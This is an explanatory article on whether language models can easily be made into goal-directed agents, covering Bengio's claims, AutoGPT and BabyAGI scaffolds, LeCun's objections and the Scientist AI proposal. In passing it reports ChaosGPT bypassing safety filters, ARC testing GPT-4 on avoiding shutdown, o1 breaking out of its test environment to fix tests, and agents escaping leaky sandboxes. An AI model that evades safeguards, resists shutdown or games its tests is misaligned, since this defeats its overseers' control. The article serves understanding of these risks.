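# Is goal-directed autonomy easy to add to language models?

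## What was claimed in 2023

Goal-directed autonomy is a computer system's ability to pursue a goal through many steps without a person choosing or approving each one. ChatGPT had very little of it when OpenAI released it in late 2022. It answered what a person typed, then did nothing more until the person typed again. In June 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, wrote in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that turning such a system into one with agency and goals "can be done easily". His evidence was AutoGPT, a free program released that spring that called OpenAI's models repeatedly to pursue a goal the user had typed in.

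Many of the agents built in 2023 disappointed their builders. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), agents had become much more capable and reliable, though basic errors still limited their usefulness. Whether the early disappointments and later progress support Bengio's claim depends on what "easily" means.

### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers make one in stages. The UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) explains that during pre-training, the network processes millions or billions of documents and predicts each next word. Its predictions are random at first and improve as the training process corrects its mistakes. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of information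 but only continues text. If it is given a question, it may well continue with more questions.

Post-training covers what developers do to the network after pretraining to make it follow instructions, reason or use tools. They can train it on examples of good answers. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries various outputs and training adjusts it towards those that earned a reward. The reward can come from people's ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

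A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a web page or send an email on its own. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal and uses the results of each to choose the next. To make an agent out of a language model, a programmer writes a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model a goal, tools and some form of memory and calls it repeatedly. Writers in 2023 often called this a "wrapper", and in 2026 many call it a "harness". *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defines a scaffold more broadly, as any method of structuring the calls to an AI system that helps it pursue goals.

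Suppose a user wants details of the cheapest Friday train from Montreal to Toronto saved in a file. The scaffold sends the model this goal and a list of tools, such as a web search and a command for writing files. The model returns some reasoning and then a tool call, which is a line in an agreed format that names the search tool and gives the search terms. The scaffold runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model, which may respond with another search or the command to write the file. The cycle continues until the model outputs a message that the task is finished or the scaffold reaches its step limit.

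This is the simplest kind of scaffold, a ReAct loop (short for reasoning and acting). The full record of reasoning, actions and results from one attempt is called a trajectory. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so everything it needs must fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. When a trajectory outgrows the window, the scaffold has to shorten it or keep notes elsewhere.

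Agency comes in degrees, and two of its components, autonomy and goal-directedness, can vary separately. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person choosing or approving its steps. Goal-directedness is how much it uses its abilities to pursue a goal, and keeps doing so when circumstances change. A program left running overnight that has drifted to another task by morning has plenty of autonomy but little goal-directedness. Recent definitions include both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt during tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. Several programs called agents in 2023 would have had trouble meeting that definition.

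### What Bengio wrote

The claim appears first in Bengio's May 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, which set out definitions, hypotheses and claims about systems that might do catastrophic harm. Bengio wrote in the summary that current language models have "little or no agency", but that people could transform them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT".

The FAQ followed a month later, written as a dialogue with a sceptic. The sceptic asks why AI should differ from other dangerous technologies that humanity has survived. Bengio answers that a technology's danger depends on its power, its autonomy and agency, and how many people can get hold of it. This answer includes the sentence about giving ChatGPT agency and goals. He later describes a superhuman "oracle", a system that answers questions and has no goals of its own, and says he is quite confident that people could build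 one that is both useful and safe. But he says "conceptually it would not be difficult" to write a wrapper that asks the oracle how to reach a goal and then acts on the advice, and that AutoGPT did exactly this with ChatGPT as the oracle. "Conceptually" is more careful than "easily", because it limits the claim to what is possible in principle and leaves open how well the resulting agent would work.

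In his argument about risk, the claim implies that a system which only answers questions may still be dangerous, even though it is not itself an agent. If other people can wrap the system in a program that acts on its answers, society needs some way to stop them as well as a safe design.

Bengio's Definition 2 describes an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals" and is able to act on them. He adds in brackets that these goals may be steps towards a goal that a person supplied. In his view, a system that is given a goal and has to work out the intermediate steps itself already has a form of autonomy. He reserves full autonomy for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, which he considers the most dangerous case. Because the definition requires only an attempt, a program that breaks a goal into steps, tries them and fails at every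 one still satisfies it.

Claim 1 of the May essay is that people could build an autonomous, goal-directed, superintelligent AI if two hypotheses hold. The first is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines, and the second is that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people. The argument is that researchers already know how to train goal-directed systems "at some level of performance" by reinforcement learning, and that improving on the pre-training that produces today's language models could make such a system superintelligent. This formal argument does not rely on AutoGPT.

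Bengio therefore named two ways to turn a language model into an agent, which were to put a program called a scaffold around the unchanged model or to train the model itself. He returned to training several times in the FAQ. He wrote that most systems trained by reinforcement learning already have goals, because the reward specifies one, and that researchers routinely swap one goal for another, as when they train a machine only to win at Go. He also addressed the objection that nobody had solved the problem of getting AI systems to form their own subgoals. He replied that existing algorithms could already find some, if not the best ones, and that subgoals seemed to emerge implicitly in GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time.

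The word "easily" applies to the scaffold route, for which AutoGPT was the evidence. Claim 1 is only that someone could build such a system, and it doesn't depend on AutoGPT. The training route was less advanced for language models than Bengio's examples may suggest. His clearest example was a game with a score. Developers did apply reinforcement learning to language models in 2023, but, as he noted, mainly to reward answers that pleased human annotators. In October of that year, the UK government still listed training models to act as autonomous agents on the internet among the "novel research directions" that might speed up progress.

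Bengio did not think that the agents of 2023 were dangerous. Someone had set up a version of AutoGPT named ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. Bengio treated this as a joke "for now", because current AI was not competent enough to wreak havoc, but he was more worried about what might happen in five or ten years. He considered AutoGPT itself "not yet dangerous because ChatGPT is not smarter than us". This attributes the agent's weakness to the model rather than the wrapper, which implies, though he did not say so, that a better model in much the same wrapper ought to make a more capable agent. That prediction could fail, because a model that answers questions well may still lack the skill of acting well over many steps. If it did fail, the argument that wrappers can turn language models into dangerous agents would be much weaker, and the case for worry would have to rest on training.

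By December the emphasis had shifted to the intentions of companies. In the *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), presented to a US Senate forum, Bengio said that companies had "set their sights on building autonomous AI", and he did not mention AutoGPT. He still said that raw intellectual capabilities "can be directed toward any goal, good or bad".

### What others wrote that year

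Other people made similar observations in 2023, and most noted both that an agent took little work to set up and that it performed badly. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) predates both of Bengio's texts. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, which combined the model with a "simple read-execute-print loop" that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In preliminary tests, ARC found it ineffective at replicating itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC could not train the model further and did not have the final version, so the tests don't show what a version trained for such tasks might have done.

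Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that within about a month of GPT-4's release, an open-source project had bypassed the model's safety filters and turned it into an autonomous agent called ChaosGPT. The agent collected research on nuclear weapons and posted messages on Twitter, but it could not form long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread.

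*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to Bengio's wording. It observes that people had "quickly adapted" the non-autonomous GPT-4 to browse the web, design and carry out chemistry experiments, and use software tools. Bengio is the paper's first author, so it adds examples to his claim but no independent support. The UK government's discussion paper is slightly more independent of him, though he sat on the panel that commented on it. It describes how scaffolds turn models into agents and gives AutoGPT as the best-known case. It reports that agents "struggle to perform most tasks" because they get stuck in loops, cannot correct themselves or fail at crucial steps, but that they could already do some things, such as finding specific information online and solving complex problems in the game Minecraft.

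The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* (2023) merged the two routes when it summarised the May essay for a general audience. To support the step from AI to agent, it cited GPT-4 playing Minecraft and browsing the internet, but also the whole field of reinforcement learning, with board games and data-centre cooling as examples. It kept the word "easily", but applied it to how people could direct a superintelligent AI towards goals rather than to what anyone could do with ChatGPT in 2023.

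### Three meanings of "easy"

Saying that goal-directed autonomy is easy to add to a language model could mean that it is easy to start, easy to make competent, or easy for anyone to do. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

"Easy to start" means that little has to be added to an existing model before it runs as an agent at all. A short program that a few people wrote quickly, without retraining the model, would be evidence for this claim, and stronger evidence if it worked with several models. Failure at the task would not be evidence against the claim, since Definition 2 requires only an attempt. Evidence against it would be a finding that the supposed agent is not one, for instance because a person has to approve or repair every step, or because the program follows a fixed list whatever the results.

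An agent is competent if it finishes what it starts, and how easy that is to achieve depends on what it takes to get there. Researchers can measure competence by success rates or by the time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human time) that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Rising scores alone would show that competence is possible but not that it is easy, since they could result from three years of work by well-funded companies. The cause of the improvement is better evidence. If a scaffold that failed with a 2023 model succeeds with a later model whose developers had not trained it to act, Bengio's implied prediction holds. If agents become competent only after extensive reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, then his training route has succeeded, but "easily" was the wrong word for ChatGPT. Agents that do well on short, clearly specified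 tasks but lose track of a goal over days or weeks would also count against him, because his claim included goals.

How easy it is depends on a person's skill, money and access. Bengio expected that people would state goals in plain language, "making it easy for almost anyone to dictate a nefarious goal", but this assumes that somebody has already built the agent. Almost nobody can build the underlying model. The UK government put the cost of developing the most capable models of 2023 at tens of millions of pounds, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the cost of a leading system by 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars. Later additions such as scaffolds, tools and further training are far cheaper, and the UK government's paper concluded that a wide range of people could make them, "provided they have easy access to pre-trained models".

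A company that sells access to its model over the internet can monitor customers and cut them off. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. Bengio told the Senate forum that a few hundred dollars had been enough to strip the safety protections from one such model, Meta's Llama 2. If people without programming skills could run capable agents on their own computers, using a free scaffold and an open-weight model, that would be strong evidence that goal-directed autonomy is easy for anyone to add. The evidence would be weaker if their agents worked only with models that a handful of companies control, or only while an engineer was on hand to fix the scaffold.

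## Arguments for and against, before the evidence

Years before ChatGPT, people argued that a sufficiently good question-answerer needs little added to become an agent, because it can answer the question of what to do next. If someone carries out the answer, reports what happened and asks again, the two together pursue a goal. A short program can carry out the answers and report the results instead. The main objections are about whether a text predictor's answers are good enough for this to work.

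### From answers to actions

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the contrast between "tool" and "agent" AI to Holden Karnofsky, who drew it in a 2011 discussion. Karnofsky described both as programs that first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a set of data. The tool then displays that action to the user with an explanation, while the agent executes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software, and he found this reassuring because a developer could leave even a very powerful AI in its tool setting. The same separation makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, since anyone who controls the second step can replace "display" with "execute".

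Bengio described the conversion for neural networks in *AI Scientists* (2023), a post he published shortly before *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He imagined a network that estimates the probability of any answer to any question, given the data it has learned from. People could use it as an oracle. They could also use it as a "goal-conditioned agent" by giving it a goal and current measurements of its surroundings and asking what action to take next. The two uses differ only in the question, so Bengio named the network the "AI Agent" even though it just answers questions.

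Let M be the question-answerer, G the goal and h the history of past actions and observations. At each step the scaffold queries M for an action, a = M(G, h), carries it out, records the result o, and adds both a and o to h. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard term "policy" for an agent's strategy, and gives the example of a network that outputs actions given goals and past observations. M fits that description once someone includes the goal and the history in its question.

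Bengio and colleagues explain how a language model can suggest useful actions by predicting text. When the prompt contains a goal, they argue, the model produces what a person with that goal would presumably have written in that context. They conclude that the right scaffolding can make even a model with no post-training behave in a goal-directed way.

Suppose a user wants to move Thursday's dental appointment to a time next week when she is free. The scaffold prompts the model with this goal for the best action. The model suggests looking at her calendar, and the scaffold opens it, which shows that she is free on Tuesday afternoon and Friday morning. The model then suggests checking the clinic's booking page, which shows an opening on Tuesday at three. The page doesn't let a patient hold two appointments, so the model suggests cancelling Thursday's, and the scaffold cancels it. Another patient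 then takes the Tuesday slot before the model suggests booking it.

Until then, most people could answer the questions. Now the user has no appointment, the booking page shows an error, and the history contains a plan that no longer works. A good answer would be to take a Friday slot if there is one and tell the user what has happened. It would be a mistake to keep trying Tuesday, or to report success because the history contains the words "book Tuesday at three". The model's own advice led to this situation. A more careful adviser might have suggested phoning the clinic before cancelling anything.

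The argument therefore depends on the unstated premise that the model answers "what next?" well in situations its own earlier actions produced. Good results on separate questions don't establish this, because the question writer chose those situations. In a loop, the model's earlier answers help determine the later questions, so one strange answer can lead to a stranger question, which is one reason to expect errors to multiply over long tasks.

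Gwern's essay argues that agents will beat tools, but it also contains a good reason to doubt that goal-directed autonomy is easy to add. He writes that a model trained only on data from human experts may have "huge gaping holes in its understanding", because experts avoid the worst mistakes and their records contain few examples of what to do after making one. He proposes reinforcement learning, in which a system acts during training, makes the mistakes itself and learns from what follows. For example, a data set of random robot arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system learning to grip has to try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. He also cites AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human Go moves and then rose from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

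Of Bengio's two routes, this argument supports training the model to act. It gives little reason to expect a program wrapped around an unchanged ChatGPT to be competent, and some reason to expect it to fail as in the dental example.

### Why people would build the loop anyway

Gwern argues on economic grounds that a person who approves every step becomes the bottleneck. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed. The faster the machine becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern cites "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, victories increasingly came from exploiting the human opponent's mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square.

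He also offers a short proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so the option of acting can only help. He adds the condition that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. A language model that someone has just put in a loop may not meet that condition. In the dental example, the user would have been better off with a tool that only listed the clinic's openings.

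The forum post *Tools want to become agents* adds to the case by pointing out that a tool looking for the best plan will consider all of its user's resources. One of the most effective is the AI itself, so the best plan may be to turn it into an agent. Another post, *llms as a planning overhang*, warns that people will build agents anyway, and that language models that already plan well would speed this up.

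*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It*, makes a more directly testable claim, that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them more driven and more like agents. Its example is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, but one anecdote is weak evidence for such a general claim. If the claim is right, a model trained to solve hard problems should do better in a loop even if its developers never trained it on agent tasks, and Bengio's two routes would be harder to tell apart.

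Most of these arguments are about why people would want to build agents. They make it likely that somebody will try, which few people now dispute, but the attempt could still fail.

### What a loop adds to a fixed model

The model's parameters don't change when a programmer puts it in a loop, and the program around it can be very simple. Part of the improvement comes from new information, as when the calendar shows which days are free. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, October 2026) shows that a loop can also let a model solve problems it could not solve alone, even when it has all the information from the start.

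A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers for each word it produces. Each layer does many calculations at once, but a longer problem doesn't get more layers. This is a handicap on problems that seem to require a long chain of steps, each depending on the last.

The example in the proof is finding a route. Given a map of N junctions joined by one-way streets, the problem is to determine whether a driver can get from junction s to junction t. In the scaffolded version, the model answers only whether a street runs directly from one given junction to another, which amounts to looking up one entry in a table. The scaffold does the rest with breadth-first search, a textbook method. It keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, takes each in turn, asks the model which others have a direct street from it, and adds any new ones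 to the list. It stops when t appears or when there are no more junctions to explore. This takes at most N² questions, or 10,000 for 100 junctions, and its memory use grows only in proportion to N.

The other half of the theorem concerns a transformer that receives the whole map as input and must answer without a scaffold. No such transformer can answer correctly for every map if it has a fixed number of layers and its size grows no faster than some power of the map's size. This is still true if it first writes out some reasoning, as long as the length of that reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

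Short reasoning doesn't help because there are too few possible versions of it. With k symbols to choose from and an input of length n, the number of possible texts of length c log₂ n is

k^(c log₂ n) = n^(c log₂ k),

which is only a power of n. A circuit of fixed depth could check all of them at the same time, so writing one of them out gives the transformer no power that such a circuit lacks.

The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have limited precision, in which case a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do no more than the shallow circuits in the class TC⁰. It also assumes that TC⁰ circuits cannot solve every problem in NL, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Finding a route is among the hardest problems in NL, so if a TC⁰ circuit could solve it, TC⁰ circuits could solve every problem in NL. Gai and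 colleagues describe the second assumption, written NL ⊄ TC⁰, as widely believed, but nobody has proved it.

The theorem supports the idea that a simple wrapper can do a lot. Breadth-first search takes a few lines of code, and the model contributes only a trivial look-up. But the hidden premise holds by construction in this setting, because every look-up is correct however the search reached that point. Asking about a street doesn't change the map, and the search can leave a dead end without penalty, whereas an agent that has cancelled an appointment may be unable to get it back.

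The paper's experiments suggest that much depends on catching mistakes. In one, a very small transformer (about 0.7 million parameters) wrote sequences of nested brackets. On sequences with an unfamiliar mix of bracket types, it got 65% right on its own. It got 87% right with a scaffold that deleted the last few symbols whenever a perfect checker found an error, but no such checker exists for most everyday tasks.

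A loop can also help without a checker. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, solved about 31% of a set of competition mathematics problems in a single attempt. When a scaffold had it write many solutions and repeatedly combine them into new ones, using 85 calls to the model per problem, accuracy rose to 43.6%. The researchers then trained a copy of the model to reproduce the whole process in one go, and its accuracy levelled off at about 36%. A larger model, with 4 billion parameters, closed the gap after the same training.

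These results suggest that a scaffold and a stronger model can partly substitute for each other. In an experiment with arithmetic problems of twenty operations, a small model trained to write out only the first few steps did far worse alone than inside a search loop. Once it had learned to write out 19 or 20 steps, it did equally well with or without the loop. The team also tested QED-Nano, a small model whose developers had already used reinforcement learning to make it unusually good at proofs. Scaffolds using up to seven calls did not clearly improve its results, although a much larger one did. The theorem covers only short reasoning, so it does not apply to a model that reasons at length before it answers.

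### What text prediction may lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio, is probably the best-known critic of the idea that language models can become capable agents. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and later founded AMI Labs, which develops an alternative to language models, so he has a commercial interest in the question. He accepts part of Bengio's reasoning. In a debate covered by the technology news site The Decoder, he argued that AI becomes dangerous only if it becomes autonomous. But he also argued that language models cannot truly plan. They therefore disagree about whether a language model can be the main component of a competent agent.

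LeCun mainly argues that choosing an action well requires predicting its results, and that predicting the next word is a different skill. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he said that hardly any of today's agentic systems can predict the results of their actions, and he called acting without such predictions a very bad way to produce an action. He wants to build systems around a world model, an internal representation of the surroundings that a system can use to predict the results of an action before taking it. JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture), the design that AMI Labs is developing, learns such representations instead of learning to continue a sequence of words.

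In the dental example, a system with a good world model would predict that the Tuesday slot might disappear once it had cancelled Thursday's. A language model might predict this too if the scaffold prompted it to consider what could go wrong, since people have often written about losing appointments. The objection is therefore stronger as a claim that language models predict consequences unreliably than as a claim that they cannot predict them at all. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports the view that they do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the results of actions.

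Even if a language model cannot plan, it might still be part of an agent that can. Bengio and colleagues distinguish implicit planning, as when a chess network proposes a move instantly, from explicit planning, in which a program compares several possible paths before it acts. A scaffold can do the explicit planning for the model, as breadth-first search does in the route-finding proof. But the search works only if it gets correct information about where each step leads. A table provides that information for a street map, but for the clinic it would have to come from the model's own expectations, which LeCun distrusts.

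If LeCun is right, agents built on language models should do well where sequences are predictable and badly where events are not. Larger language models should not close this gap, but systems with world models eventually should. As evidence, he points out that no robot can do the tasks a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can drive itself under all conditions, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. These failures are in the physical world, and an agent that works only on a computer can avoid many of the difficulties behind them.

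The Korea Times also reports LeCun's view that predicting the next word excels at coding and mathematics because their sequences are predictable. This view is compatible with much of Bengio's claim, since much of a computer agent's work is writing code, running commands and reading the output, and it can often check the result straight away. If LeCun is right, a better test is work that depends on how other people behave over weeks, such as dealing with customers and suppliers. An agent that did this work reliably would be strong evidence against his view, while agents that kept improving at code but kept failing at this work would support it.

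LeCun has not revised his main conclusion. In a lecture in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026, in French). That could be true even if Bengio is right about agents, because a program may not need human-like intelligence to pursue a goal competently. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun blamed cases of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, meaning computer environments that failed to confine the agents inside them. A leak would explain how an agent could get out, but the agent still had to find and use it, which takes some of the skill that LeCun says language models lack.

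### A question-answerer designed to have no goals

In a 2025 paper, Bengio, Cohen and others propose Scientist AI, a question-answerer meant to explain the world without becoming an agent that tries to change it. It develops an idea from the post *AI Scientists* and, like that post, has two parts.

The first part is a world model, which generates theories of cause and effect that might explain its observations. It keeps many theories at once and gives each a probability. Simpler theories start with higher probabilities. The second part is an inference machine, which takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true given X, averaged over the theories. In 2023 Bengio called the corresponding part the "AI Agent".

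Bengio and colleagues base their argument that Scientist AI is safe on three "pillars of agency": intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, such as escaping human control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it outputs only probabilities, which greatly limits its affordances, and its design is meant to leave it with no goals.

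One of the protections is the way Scientist AI would be trained. A system trained by reinforcement learning can earn more reward by changing the world around it. Scientist AI would learn from a fixed set of data and could improve its score only by changing its own parameters. The training would also aim at a single correct probability for each question, because a system with several equally good answers could pick the one that served a hidden purpose.

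There is a gap in this second protection, and the paper discusses it. A conditional probability is a ratio,

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

and if X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective. The researchers' remedy is to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable. They also accept that a real network would only approximate the correct probabilities.

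Predictions can influence the events they describe. A published forecast might swing an election, for example, so more than one forecast could come true because it was published. To prevent this, users can ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A theory with a hidden goal would need extra information to describe the goal, which would make the theory less probable. Bengio and colleagues calculate that ten extra bits would make a theory 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times less probable before the system processed any data.

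Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer. This is meant to stop it from developing an understanding of its own situation or keeping a goal over time. But the language models in today's agents have no such memory either. A scaffold supplies them with the history, and it could do the same for Scientist AI.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could turn their system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations into the next question. They describe a user who repeatedly asks what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carries out the answers with "external scaffolding". The system returns probabilities instead of instructions, but this would not matter much, because a program could list several possible actions, ask how likely each was to achieve the goal, and carry out the one with the highest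 probability.

If Scientist AI worked as intended, this might produce a better agent than a language model does. It would predict the consequences of actions well, the ability LeCun says language models lack. It would also estimate its own uncertainty reliably, so it might have warned the dental patient to secure a new slot before giving up the old one.

The paper's proposed solution is a guardrail around the system. A second copy of Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a question or an answer could lead to harm, and block it if that probability was above a set limit. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the system it was checking. Bengio and colleagues also call for security around the system and for laws and treaties, and stress that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone".

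So the paper answers the objection for people who use Scientist AI through an operator that keeps the guardrail in place. It has no technical answer for someone who obtains a copy and runs it without the guardrail. The researchers don't rule out turning a Scientist AI into an agent themselves, and suggest that one with its guardrails attached could be a good starting point for safer agents. Bengio (2025) likewise presented non-agentic AI as a possible path towards safe agents in an April talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*. He had already written in *AI Scientists* that safe designs would not stop other people from building unsafe systems, and that this problem seemed "primarily political and legal".

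## AutoGPT and BabyAGI, 2023

AutoGPT was about two months old when Bengio first cited it. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reported that Toran Bruce Richards, whose Edinburgh company applied video-game techniques to other industries, put the program online on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, released a simpler program, BabyAGI, around the same time. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" that suggested business ideas and drafted marketing material, and he wondered whether GPT-4 could run a company by itself. Nakajima told Kahn that he was mainly an investor and was new to GitHub, a code-sharing website. GPT-4 wrote much of BabyAGI for him.

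Neither man trained a model. Both programs are scaffolds around OpenAI's models, and about ten lines of pseudocode are enough to describe either.

### AutoGPT step by step

The user began by giving the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. AutoGPT copied these into a long prompt that was otherwise the same for every task. The prompt included an instruction to make decisions without the user's help, and a warning that short-term memory held only about 4,000 words, so anything important should go into a file. It also included a numbered list of twenty commands. The model could use these to search Google, open a web page and ask a question about it, read and write files, run Python code, generate an image, post a tweet, or start another copy of a GPT model and give it part of the work. One command did nothing, and another was for declaring the task complete.

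The model had to reply in JSON, a text format that programs can read. One part of the reply held its thoughts, with separate fields for reasoning, a plan and criticism of its own work. The other part named one command and its arguments. AutoGPT ran the command and only kept the thoughts in the record the model would see later. Models often broke the format, and much of AutoGPT's code dealt with reading their replies.

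*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) printed one of these replies in full. The user had set up an agent named VueGPT to build websites with Vue, a toolkit for web programmers, and wanted a to-do list application. The model proposed to check for a newer version of Vue first, gave a three-line plan, wrote "None" under "criticism", and chose a Google search as its command. AutoGPT then waited for the user, who could approve the command, approve the next N commands in advance, type feedback, or quit.

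In outline, the program did this:

```
history = empty list
memory  = empty store
repeat:
    recalled = steps in memory most similar to recent history
    prompt   = role + goals + rules + commands + recalled + recent history
    reply    = MODEL(prompt)
    thoughts, command = parse(reply)
    if the user has not approved this step in advance: ask the user
    if command is "task complete": stop
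    result = run(command)
    add reply and result to history and to memory
```

Most of this is the ReAct loop. The main addition is memory. *Autonomous Agents & Agent Simulations*, a spring 2023 post by LangChain, which makes a free library for building agents, explains why AutoGPT needed it. Earlier scaffolds sent the model every previous step each time, but AutoGPT's goals were open-ended and its runs were too long for that.

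AutoGPT therefore converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that another model produces in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q is the embedding of the current situation and v is the embedding of a stored step, the program can measure how similar they are by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results:

q · v = q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … + qₖvₖ.

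It then copies the steps with the highest totals into the next prompt. AutoGPT could use a specialised database for this search, which Xiao considered excessive. An ordinary computer can compare the current situation with 10,000 stored steps in less than a second, while each call to GPT-4 took about ten seconds. Few users could have afforded 10,000 steps anyway.

A more serious weakness is that similarity is a poor guide to what the model needs to know. Suppose a user asks AutoGPT to find three campsites within two hours of Leeds that accept dogs, and to save their names and August prices in a file. The first five cycles might go like this:

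| Cycle | Command the model chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for dog-friendly campsites near Leeds | Eight links, the first to a magazine's list of campsites |
| 2 | Open the list and ask which campsites accept dogs and what they charge | Three names but no prices |
| 3 | Open the first campsite's website and ask for its August price | No price, because the site shows prices only after a visitor selects dates |
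| 4 | Search for the campsite's name and "August price" | Several links, the first to the website from cycle 3 |
| 5 | Open that website and ask for the August price | No price |

Nothing has crashed, and each command looks reasonable on its own. A person would select some dates, phone the campsite or move on to the next one. AutoGPT had no command for the first two, so it could only move on, and the model had to generate that step itself. In cycle 6, the stored steps most similar to the current situation are the failed attempts to find this price. They fill the prompt with examples of searching for it, and a text predictor may well produce another. The three names from cycle 2 are the most useful thing the agent has found, but it has not yet saved them in the file. Once they drop out of the recent history, they will return to the prompt only if the similarity search selects that step.

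Xiao explained AutoGPT's loops in much the same way. He compared the list of commands to a very simple programming language in which GPT-4 had to write a solution. GPT-4 could fail because the language lacked the right command or because the model divided the problem badly, and he thought both were common. A programmer could easily add a check for repeated commands, but the model would still have to come up with something better to do.

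### BabyAGI step by step

AutoGPT chose one action at a time. BabyAGI kept a list of tasks and called the model three times per cycle, once to do the first task, once to suggest new tasks in the light of the result, and once to put the list in order:

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat while tasks remain:
    task   = remove the first item from tasks
    result = MODEL(do this task: objective, task, related past results)
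    store result
    new    = MODEL(suggest new tasks: objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks  = MODEL(put in order: objective, tasks + new)
```

LangChain thought that the list might help on long tasks because it kept track of how far the agent had got. Its developers had noticed that their ordinary agents sometimes forgot the original objective after a few steps, though they described this evidence as anecdotal. In BabyAGI, the objective appears in all three prompts, so the model can't lose sight of it completely. It can still bury it under other work, because the list may grow faster than the agent shortens it. Each cycle removes one task. If the model suggests m new ones on average, a list that starts with a single task contains

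1 + n(m − 1)

tasks after n cycles. With three suggestions per cycle, there are 41 tasks waiting after 20 cycles. The only protection is the call that puts them in order, and the same model makes that judgement. Nothing in the loop checks whether the agent has already achieved the objective.

The original BabyAGI also had no tools. Kahn noted that it "didn't actually execute its responses", although other developers soon wrote versions that did. If its list for the camping trip included "phone each campsite for its August price", the model could only write text. It might reply that it had no telephone, or it might make up three plausible prices. BabyAGI would then store those prices as the result of the task and copy them into later prompts, where nothing would distinguish them from prices someone had looked up.

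This first version may not count as an agent, because it only rewrote its own list and added to its own notes. AutoGPT is better evidence that agents are easy to start. It waited for approval by default, but a user could approve many commands in advance, and some people left it running all night. It worked with an unmodified model, and within weeks LangChain had written versions of both programs that let the user switch between models from different companies. Bengio was therefore right, in the first of the three senses, that goal-directed autonomy was easy to add.

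### What users found

Xiao reported that 44,000 GitHub users starred AutoGPT (roughly, bookmarked it) in seven days. People posted videos of BabyAGI looking for potential customers for a business, and Kahn mentioned others who used AutoGPT to research products and prepare for podcasts. Several people said they had used these programs to write, test and debug software.

Many others got nothing useful out of it. Chatterjee collected some of their comments in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*. One user gave AutoGPT a few tasks and paid for it to go round in a loop, and another said that it had not completed a single task successfully. A third had wasted $10 on calls to OpenAI's models but expected the program to be "amazing in a year or so". Some runs repeated themselves all night. Other users complained that the agent went off on tangents or kept choosing the command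 that did nothing.

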